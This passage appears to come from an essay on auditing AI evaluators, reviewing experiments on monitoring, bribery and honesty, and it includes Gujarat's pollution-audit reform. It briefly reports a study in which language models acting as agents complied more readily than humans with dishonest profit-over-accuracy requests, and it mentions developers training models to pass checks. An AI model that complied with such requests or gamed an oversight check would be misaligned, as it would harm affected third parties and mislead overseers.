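| 10% | $1 fine for cheating | 10% |
| 1% | $1 reward for honesty | 27% |
| 10% | $1 reward for honesty | 34% |
| 1% | $10 reward for honesty | 16% |
| 1% | $10 reward for honesty or $1 fine for cheating | 7% |

A 10% chance of a $1 fine costs a cheat only ten cents on average, so lying was the more profitable choice in every group. Even so, more than three quarters of the participants told the truth when there was no audit. Their honesty came from c, and if light checks with small penalties destroyed c, cheating should have gone up under the fines, but it went down. The difference between no audit and a 10% chance of a fine is statistically significant, but the difference between a 1% chance and a 10% chance is not, so the experiment is better evidence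 for having some penalty than for checking more often.

When participants had a 10% chance of a $1 reward for honesty, 34% cheated, compared with 24% when there was no audit. If the reward had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that small rewards crowd out people's own motivation to be honest. It is still a reason for caution about paying evaluators a small bonus for each report that passes a backcheck.

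The lowest rate of cheating, 7%, came from combining a rare $10 reward with a $1 fine. Henderson reports that this was significantly better than a 10% chance of the fine alone, but a standard test on the counts (7 cheats out of 103 people with the combination, 13 out of 124 with the fine alone) finds no significant difference. People did cheat clearly less with the combination than with no audit.

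Henderson found no single explanation for the whole pattern. The money at stake does not account for it, and a second experiment on social norms only partly fitted the results. The prospect of punishment may frighten people however unlikely it is, which would explain why a 1% chance worked nearly as well as a 10% chance. An audit firm that calculates its legal exposure may be harder to frighten than someone doing a two-minute online task.

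### Cheating on matters that nobody checks

Laird and Bailey (2016), in *Does Monitoring Reduce the Agent's Preference for Honesty?*, studied how monitoring part of what people do affects their honesty in the rest. Participants first took part in an experiment with or without monitoring, then immediately did a simple task that paid them according to their score. Half of each group reported their own scores and could safely cheat, while the experimenters verified the scores of the other half. The gap between self-reported and verified scores estimates how much the group exaggerated.

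People who had worked under monitoring tended to cheat when they had the chance, while those who had worked without it tended to report honestly. Laird and Bailey interpret this honesty as something people gave in return for having been trusted. The method compares groups, so it cannot identify which individuals cheated. But nobody in either group risked exposure when reporting their own scores, so the comparison isolates the fall in c that crowding out predicts.

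In that experiment, the monitored people might have been getting back at whoever had monitored them. Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval (2021), in *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty*, tested whether the effect extends to people and places unconnected to the check. They studied 708 passengers on buses and trams in Lyon, where inspectors checked tickets on fewer than 2% of boardings in 2017. A research assistant and an actor rode along, noted whether each of the first few passengers to board validated a ticket or pass, and followed whichever of them got off first. On the street, the actor pretended to pick up a five-euro note behind the passenger and asked whether he or she had dropped it. The researchers counted taking the note as dishonest.

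Without a ticket inspection, 32% of passengers with a valid ticket and 53% of fare dodgers took the note. After an inspection, 51% and 67% did. Honesty fell at least as much among passengers with valid tickets, who had paid no fine, as among fare dodgers. Fare dodgers may have wanted to recover their fines, but that would not explain the drop among the other passengers. The effect was larger when more inspectors had come aboard, especially among passengers with valid tickets. Galeotti and colleagues suspect that a large team of inspectors makes people think cheating is common and feel less bound to be honest themselves.

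The researchers could not choose which passengers were inspected, and the transport company inspected some lines, districts and times of day more than others. Controlling for these differences and for the passengers' apparent age, wealth and other characteristics shrank the gap among passengers with valid tickets from 19 percentage points to 15. A passenger who had just taken out a wallet for an inspector could also have honestly believed that a note fell out of it. The researchers tested passengers soon after a single inspection, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasts or whether people get used to frequent inspections.

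Galeotti and colleagues also mention *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a field experiment by Belot and Schröder, which found that monitoring employees' performance may make them less punctual. Since arriving late is not lying, the result is better evidence that monitoring loses an employer some goodwill than that it makes employees dishonest.

A backcheck on an AI evaluator would normally repeat some of the tests in the evaluator's report. An evaluator who resents the backcheck, or concludes from it that other evaluators cheat, still has good reason to describe those tests correctly. But the evaluator also decides which tests to run, which odd results to pursue and what to tell the developer informally, and repeating the published tests would not check these decisions. If the findings from Lyon carry over, tighter checking could make them worse. Omissions here are also the least likely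 to be caught, since nobody can repeat a test that the evaluator never ran.

### How secure is the evidence that checking backfires?

A stronger claim is that checking people makes them behave worse in the very thing being checked. Schulze and Frank's bribery experiment is often cited for this claim. Some participants could take a bribe without risk, while others risked being caught and losing money.

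The most corrupt participants presumably have no scruples for monitoring to crowd out, so if there are fewer of them under monitoring, deterrence must be the reason. If there are also fewer completely honest participants, crowding out must have outweighed deterrence among people who would otherwise have been completely honest. Schulze and Frank conclude that monitoring had both effects, and that we therefore cannot predict whether it will reduce corruption overall.

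The 2003 experiment may have had only a few people at the honest end, and a change among so few could easily be chance. Armantier and Boly (2008) note in *Can Corruption Be Studied in the Lab?* that 9.4% of participants acted honestly in a related experiment that Schulze and Frank published in 2000. They list the 2003 experiment among several laboratory studies that found that monitoring and punishment deter corruption.

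Pay mattered in Schulze and Frank's experiment because participants could lose it. Schulze and Frank found no sign that a higher salary made people more honest out of satisfaction or gratitude. This supports the L term of the honesty condition, since a check deters people more when they have more to lose.

Other evidence suggests that monitoring backfires only above a certain level. *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2004) reports an experiment with 182 students in Lyon, half acting as principals and half as workers. The workers uncovered a hilly curve on a computer screen in steps and tried to reach a height of 75 within a minute. They lost no points for slow steps, but they usually needed fast ones as well, which lost them an average of 20 points. In each round the principal chose the chance of an audit, from 0% to 100%. A worker earned 100 points unless an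 audit found a height below 75. In that case the worker earned 60 points for a height of at least 40 and 20 points for anything lower.

A selfish worker can reach 40 for free and should stop there as long as an audit is unlikely. At an audit rate of 50%, the expected fine of 20 points equals the cost of going on to 75, so the worker should start making the effort at that rate. Many of the students were not that selfish. About a quarter reached the target when the principal had chosen no audits, and nearly a third did so when the chance of an audit was between 10% and 30%. Audits still reduced the share of workers who stopped below 40, from 18% without audits to 4% with them, and higher audit rates brought more workers up to the target.

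Dickinson and Villeval expected crowding out to depend on how well the principal and the worker knew each other. In half of the rounds the computer matched strangers anonymously, and in the other half the same pair stayed together for ten rounds, after talking for five minutes about their families, hobbies and favourite bands. In some sessions the principal earned more when the worker did better, while in others the principal received a fixed sum.

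Crowding out appeared in only one of the four combinations, where the pair knew each other and the principal profited from the worker's effort. For strangers in the same sessions, each additional ten percentage points of audit probability was associated with about 1.1 more units of height. For acquainted pairs, the estimated effect was about zero. On that estimate, heavier monitoring made acquainted workers try neither harder nor less hard on average.

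The evidence for the drop that Dickinson and Villeval describe at high audit rates is weaker. Above 50%, acquainted workers achieved less than strangers did, but the difference was significant only at the 14% level, not the usual 5%. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because principals chose the audit rate themselves and raised it after a poor result. When a pair stays together, a lazy worker attracts more audits, which can make it look as if the audits caused the laziness. That cannot be the whole explanation, because principals on a fixed sum also reacted to poor results and no crowding out appeared in their sessions.

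Schulze and Frank expected crowding out when monitoring is half-hearted, while Dickinson and Villeval found signs of it when monitoring is heavy. Both could be right about different situations. But if crowding out can happen in either case, almost any disappointing result from a check can be blamed on it, and regulators get little guidance on how much checking is too much.

The students in Lyon also had nothing to report. A student who stopped at a height of 40 was shirking, which is more like an evaluator running too few tests than one hiding a result. As far as the experiment applies to evaluators, it suggests that the effect of checking depends on who does it. A distant accreditation body that inspects many evaluators resembles the anonymous principals, whose audits worked. A manager who suddenly starts checking a familiar colleague's work is more likely to cause offence.

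In a call-centre experiment that Dickinson and Villeval cite, employees generally took advantage of weaker monitoring, but those who considered their employer fair did not react when the monitoring rate changed. So c seems to depend on how people feel about the principal as well as on how often the principal checks.

### Bribed exam graders

The participants most like auditors were 166 exam graders in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Armantier and Boly hired them through a recruitment firm, and none of them knew the job was an experiment. Each graded the same 20 dictations by counting the mistakes, and a paper with more than 15 failed. The eleventh paper contained 20 mistakes and came with a banknote and a message asking the grader to find only a few, in effect to issue a false clean report.

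In one group, nobody checked the grades. Graders in another group learned beforehand that someone would regrade five of their 20 papers, chosen at random, and fine them according to the worst discrepancy. This backcheck had a 25% chance of covering any given paper. Armantier and Boly repeated the experiment in Montreal with 125 people who knew they were in a study.

In Ouagadougou, 48% of graders took the bribe without the backcheck and 41% with it. In Montreal, the figures were 67% and 66%. Neither change was statistically significant. The two groups in Ouagadougou had only 37 and 44 members, so the true effect there could be anything from a fall of nearly 30 percentage points to a rise of about 15. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the backcheck reduced bribery, had no effect or increased it.

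The backcheck could expose a false grade but not a bribe, so a grader who took the money and failed the paper anyway ran no risk. Among graders in Ouagadougou who took the bribe, half failed the paper when there was no backcheck and 72% did when there was one, as we would expect if the backcheck deterred false grades. But fewer than 20 people in each group had taken the money, and the statistical analysis found no general effect on false grades. It did find an effect among women, who failed the briber more often in both cities when they faced the backcheck.

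The backcheck also affected how graders marked the other nine papers. Graders who had taken the bribe marked these less accurately than those who had refused it, perhaps because they preferred to look incompetent rather than corrupt. The bribe-takers were more accurate when they faced the backcheck, and greater accuracy would reduce their expected fine. The backcheck covered these papers too, so this result does not contradict the Lyon findings about matters that nobody checks.

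Higher pay reduced bribe-taking more clearly. When Armantier and Boly raised the graders' pay by 40% without adding any check, the share who took the bribe fell to 37% in Ouagadougou and 48% in Montreal. The Montreal graders had no fear of losing their pay, so their result is hard to reconcile with Schulze and Frank's finding that salary matters only through the risk of losing it. But better-paid graders who took the bribe were more likely to pass the paper in return.

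Armantier and Boly's later article, *A controlled field experiment on corruption* (2011), concludes that monitoring and punishment can deter corruption. They cannot rule out that more intense monitoring also crowds out honesty, but their data do not show that this happened.

The incentives alone can explain the weak effect of the backcheck in the earlier experiment. The bribe (B in the honesty condition) was worth 1,000 francs. To pass the paper, an accurate grader had to hide five mistakes, which carried a fine of 2,000 francs if the paper was regraded. The chance of regrading was 25%, so the expected fine (qL) was 500 francs, half the bribe. A grader therefore needed scruples worth at least another 500 francs to stay honest. To keep a grader with no scruples honest, the fine would have had to be 4,000 francs, out of the 5,000 that the whole job paid.

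## What happens when the monitor can be bought, or is known to be weak?

The backcheck on the exam graders in Ouagadougou carried too small a fine to deter much cheating, but it took place as announced. Many real checks are not carried out as announced. A law may provide for inspections that nobody performs, and inspectors who do arrive may take bribes to ignore violations. Researchers have built small versions of such arrangements, and in one of them people were less honest under a check that was never carried out than with no check at all.

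### A threat with nothing behind it

In *Breaking bad*, Hakimov and Kajackaite (2024) ran an online cheating game with 1,014 people from the general population, recruited through advertisements by a laboratory in Valencia. In each of 20 rounds, a participant clicked on one of ten boxes, saw a number between 1 and 10, and reported it. The experimenters later picked one round at random and paid the reported number in euros, so participants could expect to earn more by exaggerating.

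The experimenters told one group that they expected the truth and would not check. A second group faced a 30% chance of a check in every round, and anyone caught lying earned nothing for that round. A third group was told only that each member had an even chance of being under either set of rules. Members of this group learned after each round whether a check had taken place, so those who never saw one could gradually infer that they were under the no-check rules. After ten rounds without a check, the probability that they were was 97%.

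People who knew that nobody would check told the truth 82% of the time, and the 30% check did not significantly change this. In the third group, those who never faced a check began about as honest as everyone else, but over the last ten rounds they told the truth about 11 percentage points less often than people who had known from the start there would be no checks.

The working check seems to have made no difference because it had two effects that cancelled out. Compared with the group without checks, the share of people who lied at least once was about 15 percentage points higher, but those who lied did so less often. Hakimov and Kajackaite conclude that announcing the check weakened people's scruples, while the risk of losing the money deterred them. Announcing a check that never happens can still weaken scruples, but it won't deter people once they realise that no check is coming.

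Their model shows how this works. Suppose that lying makes someone feel as bad as losing €4.50 would. Without checks, reporting a 10 is worth €5.50 to her after guilt, so she lies whenever she draws a 5 or less. Now suppose that announcing a 30% check halves her guilt to the equivalent of €2.25. While the check operates, falsely reporting a 10 earns €7 on average, or €4.75 after guilt, so she lies on a 4 or less. If the check turns out not to exist, *q* in the honesty condition falls back to zero but *c* stays at €2.25, so the lie is worth €7.75 after guilt and she lies on a 7 or less.

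The small remaining chance of a check may have made the third group less honest. To test this, Hakimov and Kajackaite told another group that the chance of a check was 0.03%, which is what a careful member of the third group would have calculated by the last round. This group was about as honest as the one without checks, so a check known to be weak did not measurably reduce honesty, while the possibility of a strong check did.

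The least honest people were told at the outset that they might face the 30% check and then, before the first round, that they would not. They told the truth only 60% of the time. The model predicts some harm from withdrawing the threat, but not that these people would lie so much more than those who had to work out that no check was coming. Some may have taken the explicit announcement as a hint to lie.

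The damage may last because some people are honest only as long as they think others are. They take the threat of a strong check as a sign that cheating is common, and withdrawing the threat does not change their minds. Galeotti and colleagues suspected something similar in their study on Lyon's trams.

The group without checks may have been more honest than usual because a promise not to check also expresses trust. That can't be the whole explanation, since the group with the 0.03% check received no such promise and was just as honest. The experimenters also avoided deceiving anyone, so no participant heard a firm promise of checks that later proved false. A regulator that breaks such a promise might do either more or less damage than this experiment found.

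An overseer of AI evaluators could easily announce surprise backchecks and then lack the staff to do them. Evaluators may then become less careful than if it had announced nothing. On this evidence, the overseer would do better to promise only the few backchecks it can carry out.

### When the monitor takes bribes

Checks also fail when the monitor sells its report. *Certainty and Severity of Punishment in Crime and Corruption Deterrence* (Jing and Riyanto, 2022) tested this with 198 students in Singapore, using Ortner and Chassang's model of secret, random rewards.

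The students played in pairs, one as the agent and the other as the monitor. The agent could take a forbidden action that earned 20 points but brought a fine of 40 if the monitor reported it. The monitor always saw what the agent did, and the agent could offer a bribe to the monitor to falsely report no violation. With a known probability, the experimenters exposed a false report and took away the monitor's wage for that round. The wage was zero half the time and varied otherwise, and only the monitor knew how much it was.

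The table gives the results for six groups. The expected loss is the chance of exposure multiplied by the average wage, which is the term *qL* in the honesty condition.

| Chance of exposure | Average wage | Expected loss | Rounds in which the monitor took a bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 | 5.75 | 38.2% |
| 75% | 11.5 | 8.63 | 23.1% |
| 50% | 17.25 | 8.63 | 28.3% |
| 25% | 23 | 5.75 | 31.6% |
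| 37.5% | 23 | 8.63 | 31.6% |
| 25% | 34.5 | 8.63 | 36.5% |

Raising the expected loss from 5.75 to 8.63 reduced bribe-taking only where exposure was already fairly likely. A higher chance of exposure and a higher wage both made monitors more honest when they started from a 50% chance of exposure, but neither had a detectable effect when they started from 25%. If only the expected loss mattered, the reduction should have been the same each time.

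At the lowest chance of exposure, better-paid monitors took bribes somewhat more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. Agents offered them larger bribes, averaging 5.6 points instead of 4.7. For the same offer, better-paid monitors were less likely to accept. Jing and Riyanto suggest that the larger bribes outweighed the higher wage. Mookherjee and Png had warned that higher penalties might have this effect.

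The results are less encouraging for the idea of secret rewards. The model predicted that nobody would take the forbidden action in the four groups with the higher expected loss, but agents in those groups took it in 48% to 59% of rounds. Each pair of students stayed together for 24 rounds, which may have let them settle into a deal that the model leaves out. An evaluator embedded at a developer would have far more time to settle into such a deal.

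Results from other experiments conflict on whether the chance of exposure matters more than the penalty. *Anti-corruption policy making, discretionary power and institutional quality* (Boly and Gillanders, 2018) reviews several, including one in which a 0.3% chance of detection was enough to reduce bribery because anyone caught had to leave without pay. Jing and Riyanto cite a study in which a small chance of a high fine worked better than a large chance of a low one. Their own finding therefore doesn't establish a general rule, but it suggests that paying evaluators more, so that they have more to lose, may achieve little if hardly anyone re-tests their work.

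### When officials set the check on themselves

The person who decides how likely exposure will be may have something to hide. Boly and Gillanders studied this problem with 262 participants in Nairobi, most of them university students. Each played a public official with a salary of 1,140 units and a fund of 2,280 units for social projects. The experimenters doubled whatever was left in the funds and gave it to real charities.

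The first official in each pair could steal 760 units or nothing. In some groups this official also chose the chance of detection, from 0% to 30%, and anyone caught lost the stolen money and their salary. The first official chose an average chance of 17% when the check applied only to the second official, but less than 11% when it applied to both.

Officials chose a weaker check for themselves even in rounds when they stole nothing. Most stole in some rounds and not in others, so they may have sympathized with thieves or wanted to keep the option of stealing. But few chose to abolish detection altogether, and the average level of detection they chose stayed well above zero. Boly and Gillanders suggest that people who think corruption is wrong feel uncomfortable doing nothing about it.

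The power to set the check may have encouraged theft. Officials with this power stole in 74% of rounds, whether or not the check applied to them. Those with no check stole in 57% of rounds and those under a fixed 30% check in 60%, a difference that is not significant.

The strongest check, a 30% chance of losing everything, deterred nobody. An official who stole and escaped detection kept 1,900 units instead of 1,140, so stealing paid more on average than honesty at any detection rate below 40%. (The paper's appendix puts the threshold at 25%, but it treats the stolen sum as a third of the salary, when it was two thirds.) At 30%, an official without scruples therefore still had a financial reason to steal.

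Boly and Gillanders conclude that exempting rule-makers from their own rules, at least for a time, could lead to stricter rules. AI developers can't be exempted, because they are the ones who need checking. Under the White House accord, each company finds its own external auditor, much as the officials in Nairobi set the check that applied to them. If companies behave similarly, they will choose auditors weaker than an outsider would want but not entirely useless.

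### Who appoints the monitor and who else can report

A monitor's effort may depend on who gave it the job. In *Transparency, Wages, and the Separation of Powers* (2007), Azfar and Nelson had some participants enforce the rules against embezzlement. Boly and Gillanders report that elected enforcers worked harder than appointed ones. An elected monitor keeps its job by satisfying the people corruption harms. Nobody proposes to elect AI evaluators, but a regulator or a group of insurers could appoint them, and either would lose more from a false clean report than the developer would.

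A monitor's effort matters because people respond to it. *Corruption in Public Service Delivery* (Barr, Lindelow and Serneels, 2009) built on Azfar and Nelson's design. Boly and Gillanders report that a 44% increase in the probability of detection reduced embezzlement by 27%. Higher wages had little effect, which Jing and Riyanto attribute to the penalty, since people who were caught lost what they had taken but kept their wages.

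Adding a different kind of monitor can help where an official one is weak. In a bribery experiment by Serra (2012), a 4% risk of detection by auditors did not significantly reduce bribery, but combining the audits with reports from citizens did. Serra suggests that officials may have feared the citizens' disapproval, disliked the thought of betrayal, or overestimated their chance of punishment. If they overestimated it, experience might eventually correct them, and bribery could return.

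But more monitors are not always better. Boly and Gillanders cite an experiment in which corruption increased under the "four-eyes principle", which requires two officials to make a decision together. In another experiment, rotating staff reduced bribery. Two evaluators who write a joint report are therefore a poor substitute for an independent backcheck.

### Monitors who must pay to report

Monitors often lose something by reporting a problem, such as time or a good relationship with the client. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, by Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, describes an online game that included such a loss, with 2,506 participants in nine countries. An "investor" could offer a "public servant" a bribe. A bribe of the right size would benefit both of them at the expense of a third person. In some versions, a monitor could give up 5 points to report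 the offer. Half of the reports failed at random, and the investor lost 20 points if the report succeeded.

The presence of a monitor reduced the chance that an investor offered a bribe by about ten percentage points. If everyone were selfish and expected others to be, it would have had no effect, because a selfish monitor would never pay to report. The reduction seems to have come from investors' expectations. Those who thought the monitor would report them were about 20 points less likely to offer a bribe, and once Alysandratos and colleagues controlled for this, the monitor's presence made no further difference.

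The researchers measured these expectations but did not vary them. People who dislike bribery may both avoid it and expect others to report it, so the expectation of a report may not have caused all of the difference.

Investors' expectations were also partly wrong. German monitors reported slightly less often than American ones, a difference that could easily be chance, but investors believed they were about nine percentage points more likely to report. Investors also did not anticipate that monitors would be five to seven points less likely to report an investor from their own country. An evaluator who used to work with a developer's staff might feel a similar reluctance, though sharing a profession or office is not the same as sharing a nationality.

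Being a monitor may also make people more scrupulous. The experimenters assigned roles at random, and monitors later judged bribery less acceptable than investors did. This effect runs in the opposite direction to crowding out, but the researchers measured it within the same session and it may not last.

Observers may also be willing to pay when the wrongdoing involves an AI system. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026), 600 people told either a human or an AI agent how to report the results of die rolls. They could ask the agent to put profit ahead of accuracy, at a possible cost to a charity. People made more dishonest requests of AI agents than of human ones, and the three language models used as agents complied more readily than humans did.

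A separate group of 300 observers could pay to flag a request, which cancelled the gain and gave the money to the charity. They were more likely to flag more unethical requests, and it made no difference whether a human or an AI agent had received the request. Because AI agents received worse requests, observers flagged requests to them more often. Purcell and colleagues calculate that this offset the extra harm from using AI agents.

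These observers had an easier job than a real evaluator because they could read the request itself, and flagging it was sure to stop the gain. An evaluator usually has to infer a developer's intent from test results, and the developer may dispute the inference or end the relationship. Still, the experiment suggests that people who see clear evidence of misconduct will often give up some money to stop it, even when they could stay silent.

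### When a machine checks people

AI models increasingly act as the monitor, and people may behave differently when a machine checks what they say. A cheat may fear a machine more because it seems consistent and harder to persuade. But being caught by a machine may be less embarrassing, because it does not form an opinion of anyone's character. Earlier studies found that people lied more to machines than to other people, but in those studies nobody could detect the lie.

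Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, added the risk of detection. Participants saw a random number in private and earned more for reporting a higher one, but a check by a person or a machine could expose a false report and lead to a large fine. Some participants knew the checker's rules, while others faced an ambiguous process.

People exaggerated significantly more to the machine than to the person when the rules were ambiguous, but about as much to both when the rules were clear. They also exaggerated more to a machine with ambiguous rules than to one with clear rules. When a machine checked their reports under ambiguous rules, fewer people told small lies, and reports tended to be either completely honest or as high as possible.

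One possible reason is that when people don't know what triggers the fine, they can't count on a small lie being much safer than a large one. Those who decide to lie may then lie as much as they can. Whatever the reason, an overseer who tells developers only that an AI system will examine their safety records might encourage larger lies.

If an overseer published everything about the check, a developer could prepare its records, or even train its models, to pass. The overseer could instead explain how it selects records, what counts as a false statement and what the penalty is, but keep the individual test questions secret. The experiment did not test this compromise, so it's unclear how much openness would be enough.

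### From the laboratory to the audit firm

In most of these experiments, people responded to what they expected the monitor to do, and they were often mistaken. A weak monitor can therefore deter people for a while because they overestimate it. Alysandratos and colleagues advise authorities to publicise their enforcement. That is good advice for an authority that enforces its rules, but one that rarely does has an incentive to hide its record, because publishing it would show how small the risk is. The body that oversees AI evaluators could have the same incentive, so outsiders would need a way to count the backchecks it completes.

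Most of the participants were students, who may be less honest than the people who audit AI systems. Hakimov and Kajackaite found more honesty in their general sample than comparable experiments had, and they attribute this partly to not using students. Professional auditors also have training and a reputation to protect. But none of these experiments shows how working for the same client for years would affect them.

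Participants in the cheating game earned only €11.70 on average, including a €5 fee for taking part. The results are still of some use, because removing the threat of a check appears to have affected lying more than a fiftyfold increase in the reward did in an earlier study. But even that larger reward was tiny compared with the $40m that a delayed release cost the developer in the earlier example.

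Boly and Gillanders argue that a laboratory result is useful if its direction carries over, even if its size does not. That is reasonable for a simple effect, but some of the results here combine two opposing effects. The working 30% check made no overall difference because deterrence and weakened scruples cancelled out. If an auditor that was caught lost its licence instead of a few euros, deterrence might easily outweigh the weakened scruples. The finding about checks that never come depends less on the stakes, because even a large penalty does not deter people who know that nobody will ever impose it.

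The evidence on bribable monitors is the hardest to apply. It comes from one group of students, and Jing and Riyanto kept words such as "crime" and "corruption" out of the instructions. Taking a payment may have felt like an ordinary move in a game, so the students probably had fewer scruples than an auditor who knows that a false report could endanger people. Each student also decided alone, whereas in an audit firm the partner who wants to keep the client may not be the person who found the fault.

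## What changes when the audited firm no longer chooses and pays its auditor?

Few laboratory experiments on monitors include a client whom the monitor hopes to keep, but real auditors nearly always have one. When Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) published *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. They worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat to change this for about half of the plants in their study, which neither chose nor paid their auditors for two years.

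### The old system in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit team members needed technical degrees, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports and close plants that broke the rules.

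The low price of audits suggested that auditors were not doing the work. The payments that plants reported averaged about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and hardly looked at them. Industry went to court to have them abolished, complaining that the regulator never followed up on them.

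To find out how accurate the auditors' reports were, Duflo and colleagues hired independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same points in the plants. The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, and that 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 19% of plants in that narrow range and 59% above the limit.

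Many auditors probably took no measurement and wrote down a number that would attract no attention. Their readings clustered just below the limit. If that cluster had come from plants spending as little as possible on cleaning their emissions, the colleges would have found it too, and they didn't. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, and an auditor who wanted only to please a client would have had no reason to hide a very low reading.

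### A new way to hire auditors

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to private audits. Duflo and colleagues put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of the work and a small profit.
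- Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges took readings at a sample of plants in both groups. Auditors at the old-system plants did not know that anyone might check their work, and the regulator never received those results.

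The table shows how often the auditors and the colleges found a reading within the legal limit, across eight pollutants. The figures for the new rules are calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates of the difference between the two groups.

| | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to backchecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
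| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 81%. Under the old system, 44% of plant readings broke the limit, and auditors hid about two thirds of these violations. Under the new rules, they hid about one in seven. These are net figures, so a false report of a violation would cancel out a false report of compliance. The gap between reported and actual violation rates disappeared for air pollutants, but about 11 percentage points remained for water pollutants.

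Plants polluted less when their auditors became more truthful. The colleges measured 408 plants from both groups about six months after the last audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new rules. The share of readings within the limit barely changed because nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme polluters in the old-system group also account for part of the difference, and the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

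The regulator's enforcement practices explain why only the dirtiest plants reacted. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An accurate report therefore posed a serious risk to a very dirty plant but little risk to one slightly over the limit.

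A simultaneous experiment in Gujarat that doubled inspections seems to have reduced pollution less than the audit reform did. The researchers' report to their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives a preliminary estimate that pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two reforms' effects could also be due to chance.

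### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Most of the result might be due to random assignment, which removed the auditor's prospect of winning future work with a clean report (the ΔV term in the honesty condition), or to backchecks, which raised the chance of exposure.

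Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Since this compares the same firms, the reform did more than attract better auditors. Higher income cannot explain the difference either, because each firm had the same finances whichever plant it audited.

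Comparing these firms' readings with the backchecks gives weaker evidence. The estimated improvement is smaller, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 12% of the time. We can be confident that the same firms reported more pollution under the new rules, but a little less confident about how much of the change came from greater accuracy. Still, it looks as though a firm could invent readings for one plant and report truthfully on another in the same season, which would make it hard for accreditation to pick out honest firms.

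The bonus began in the second year, after the other changes, so its effect can be examined separately. During the first year, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules gradually fell, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. It looks as if auditors who had been underreporting pollution stopped when their pay began to depend on accuracy. But the bonus was not randomly assigned, so something else that changed for these plants at the start of the year could have caused the jump.

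Auditors under the new rules were already reporting more pollution at the beginning of the first year, when everyone earned the same fee and nobody had announced a penalty for inaccuracy, so the bonus does not explain the whole effect. They may, however, have feared losing their place in the scheme. The comparison with backchecks in both groups comes from the end of the second year, so the 81% reduction reflects all the changes together, including the bonus. It might have been much smaller without the bonus.

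Backchecks may also have improved reporting independently of the other reforms. Audit firms that had recently had one began reporting more accurately at plants still under the old system, perhaps because they came to expect backchecks there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The fee by itself gave auditors little reason to be honest. Doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above what other plants paid. On average, an auditor would have made more money by taking the fee and inventing the readings. A fee that covers the cost of an audit makes honest work possible, but auditors need another incentive to do it.

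Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone backchecks their reports. If nobody backchecks, a plant can secretly pay its assigned auditor. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Although this is reasoning rather than a result, it means that a government that introduced only a central fund could not cite Gujarat as proof that the fund would work.

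The benefits of the full package may well have exceeded its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300 from cleaner air and water, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. They also note that two years may be too short to see the reform become less effective, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Fixed prices and car owners who shop around

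New York State sets the price of emissions tests, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, but lets customers choose which private garage or dealer tests their vehicle. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests done at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010.

The test fee is a small part of what a garage can earn from a customer. Annual service and repairs on an ordinary car can cost more than $2,000, with gross margins of around 50%, and owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year. This future repair business serves as what Tirole calls a side payment to the supervisor, which here is the garage.

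Each additional competing station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, this increase meant that roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed passed instead.

Bennett and colleagues had no second measurement of the cars, so they inferred cheating from the pattern of passes, which is fairly convincing. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when there were more stations nearby. Competition raised pass rates for cars built before 2001, whose on-board computers were easier to fool, but had little effect on newer ones. It also did not affect pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less inclined to shop around.

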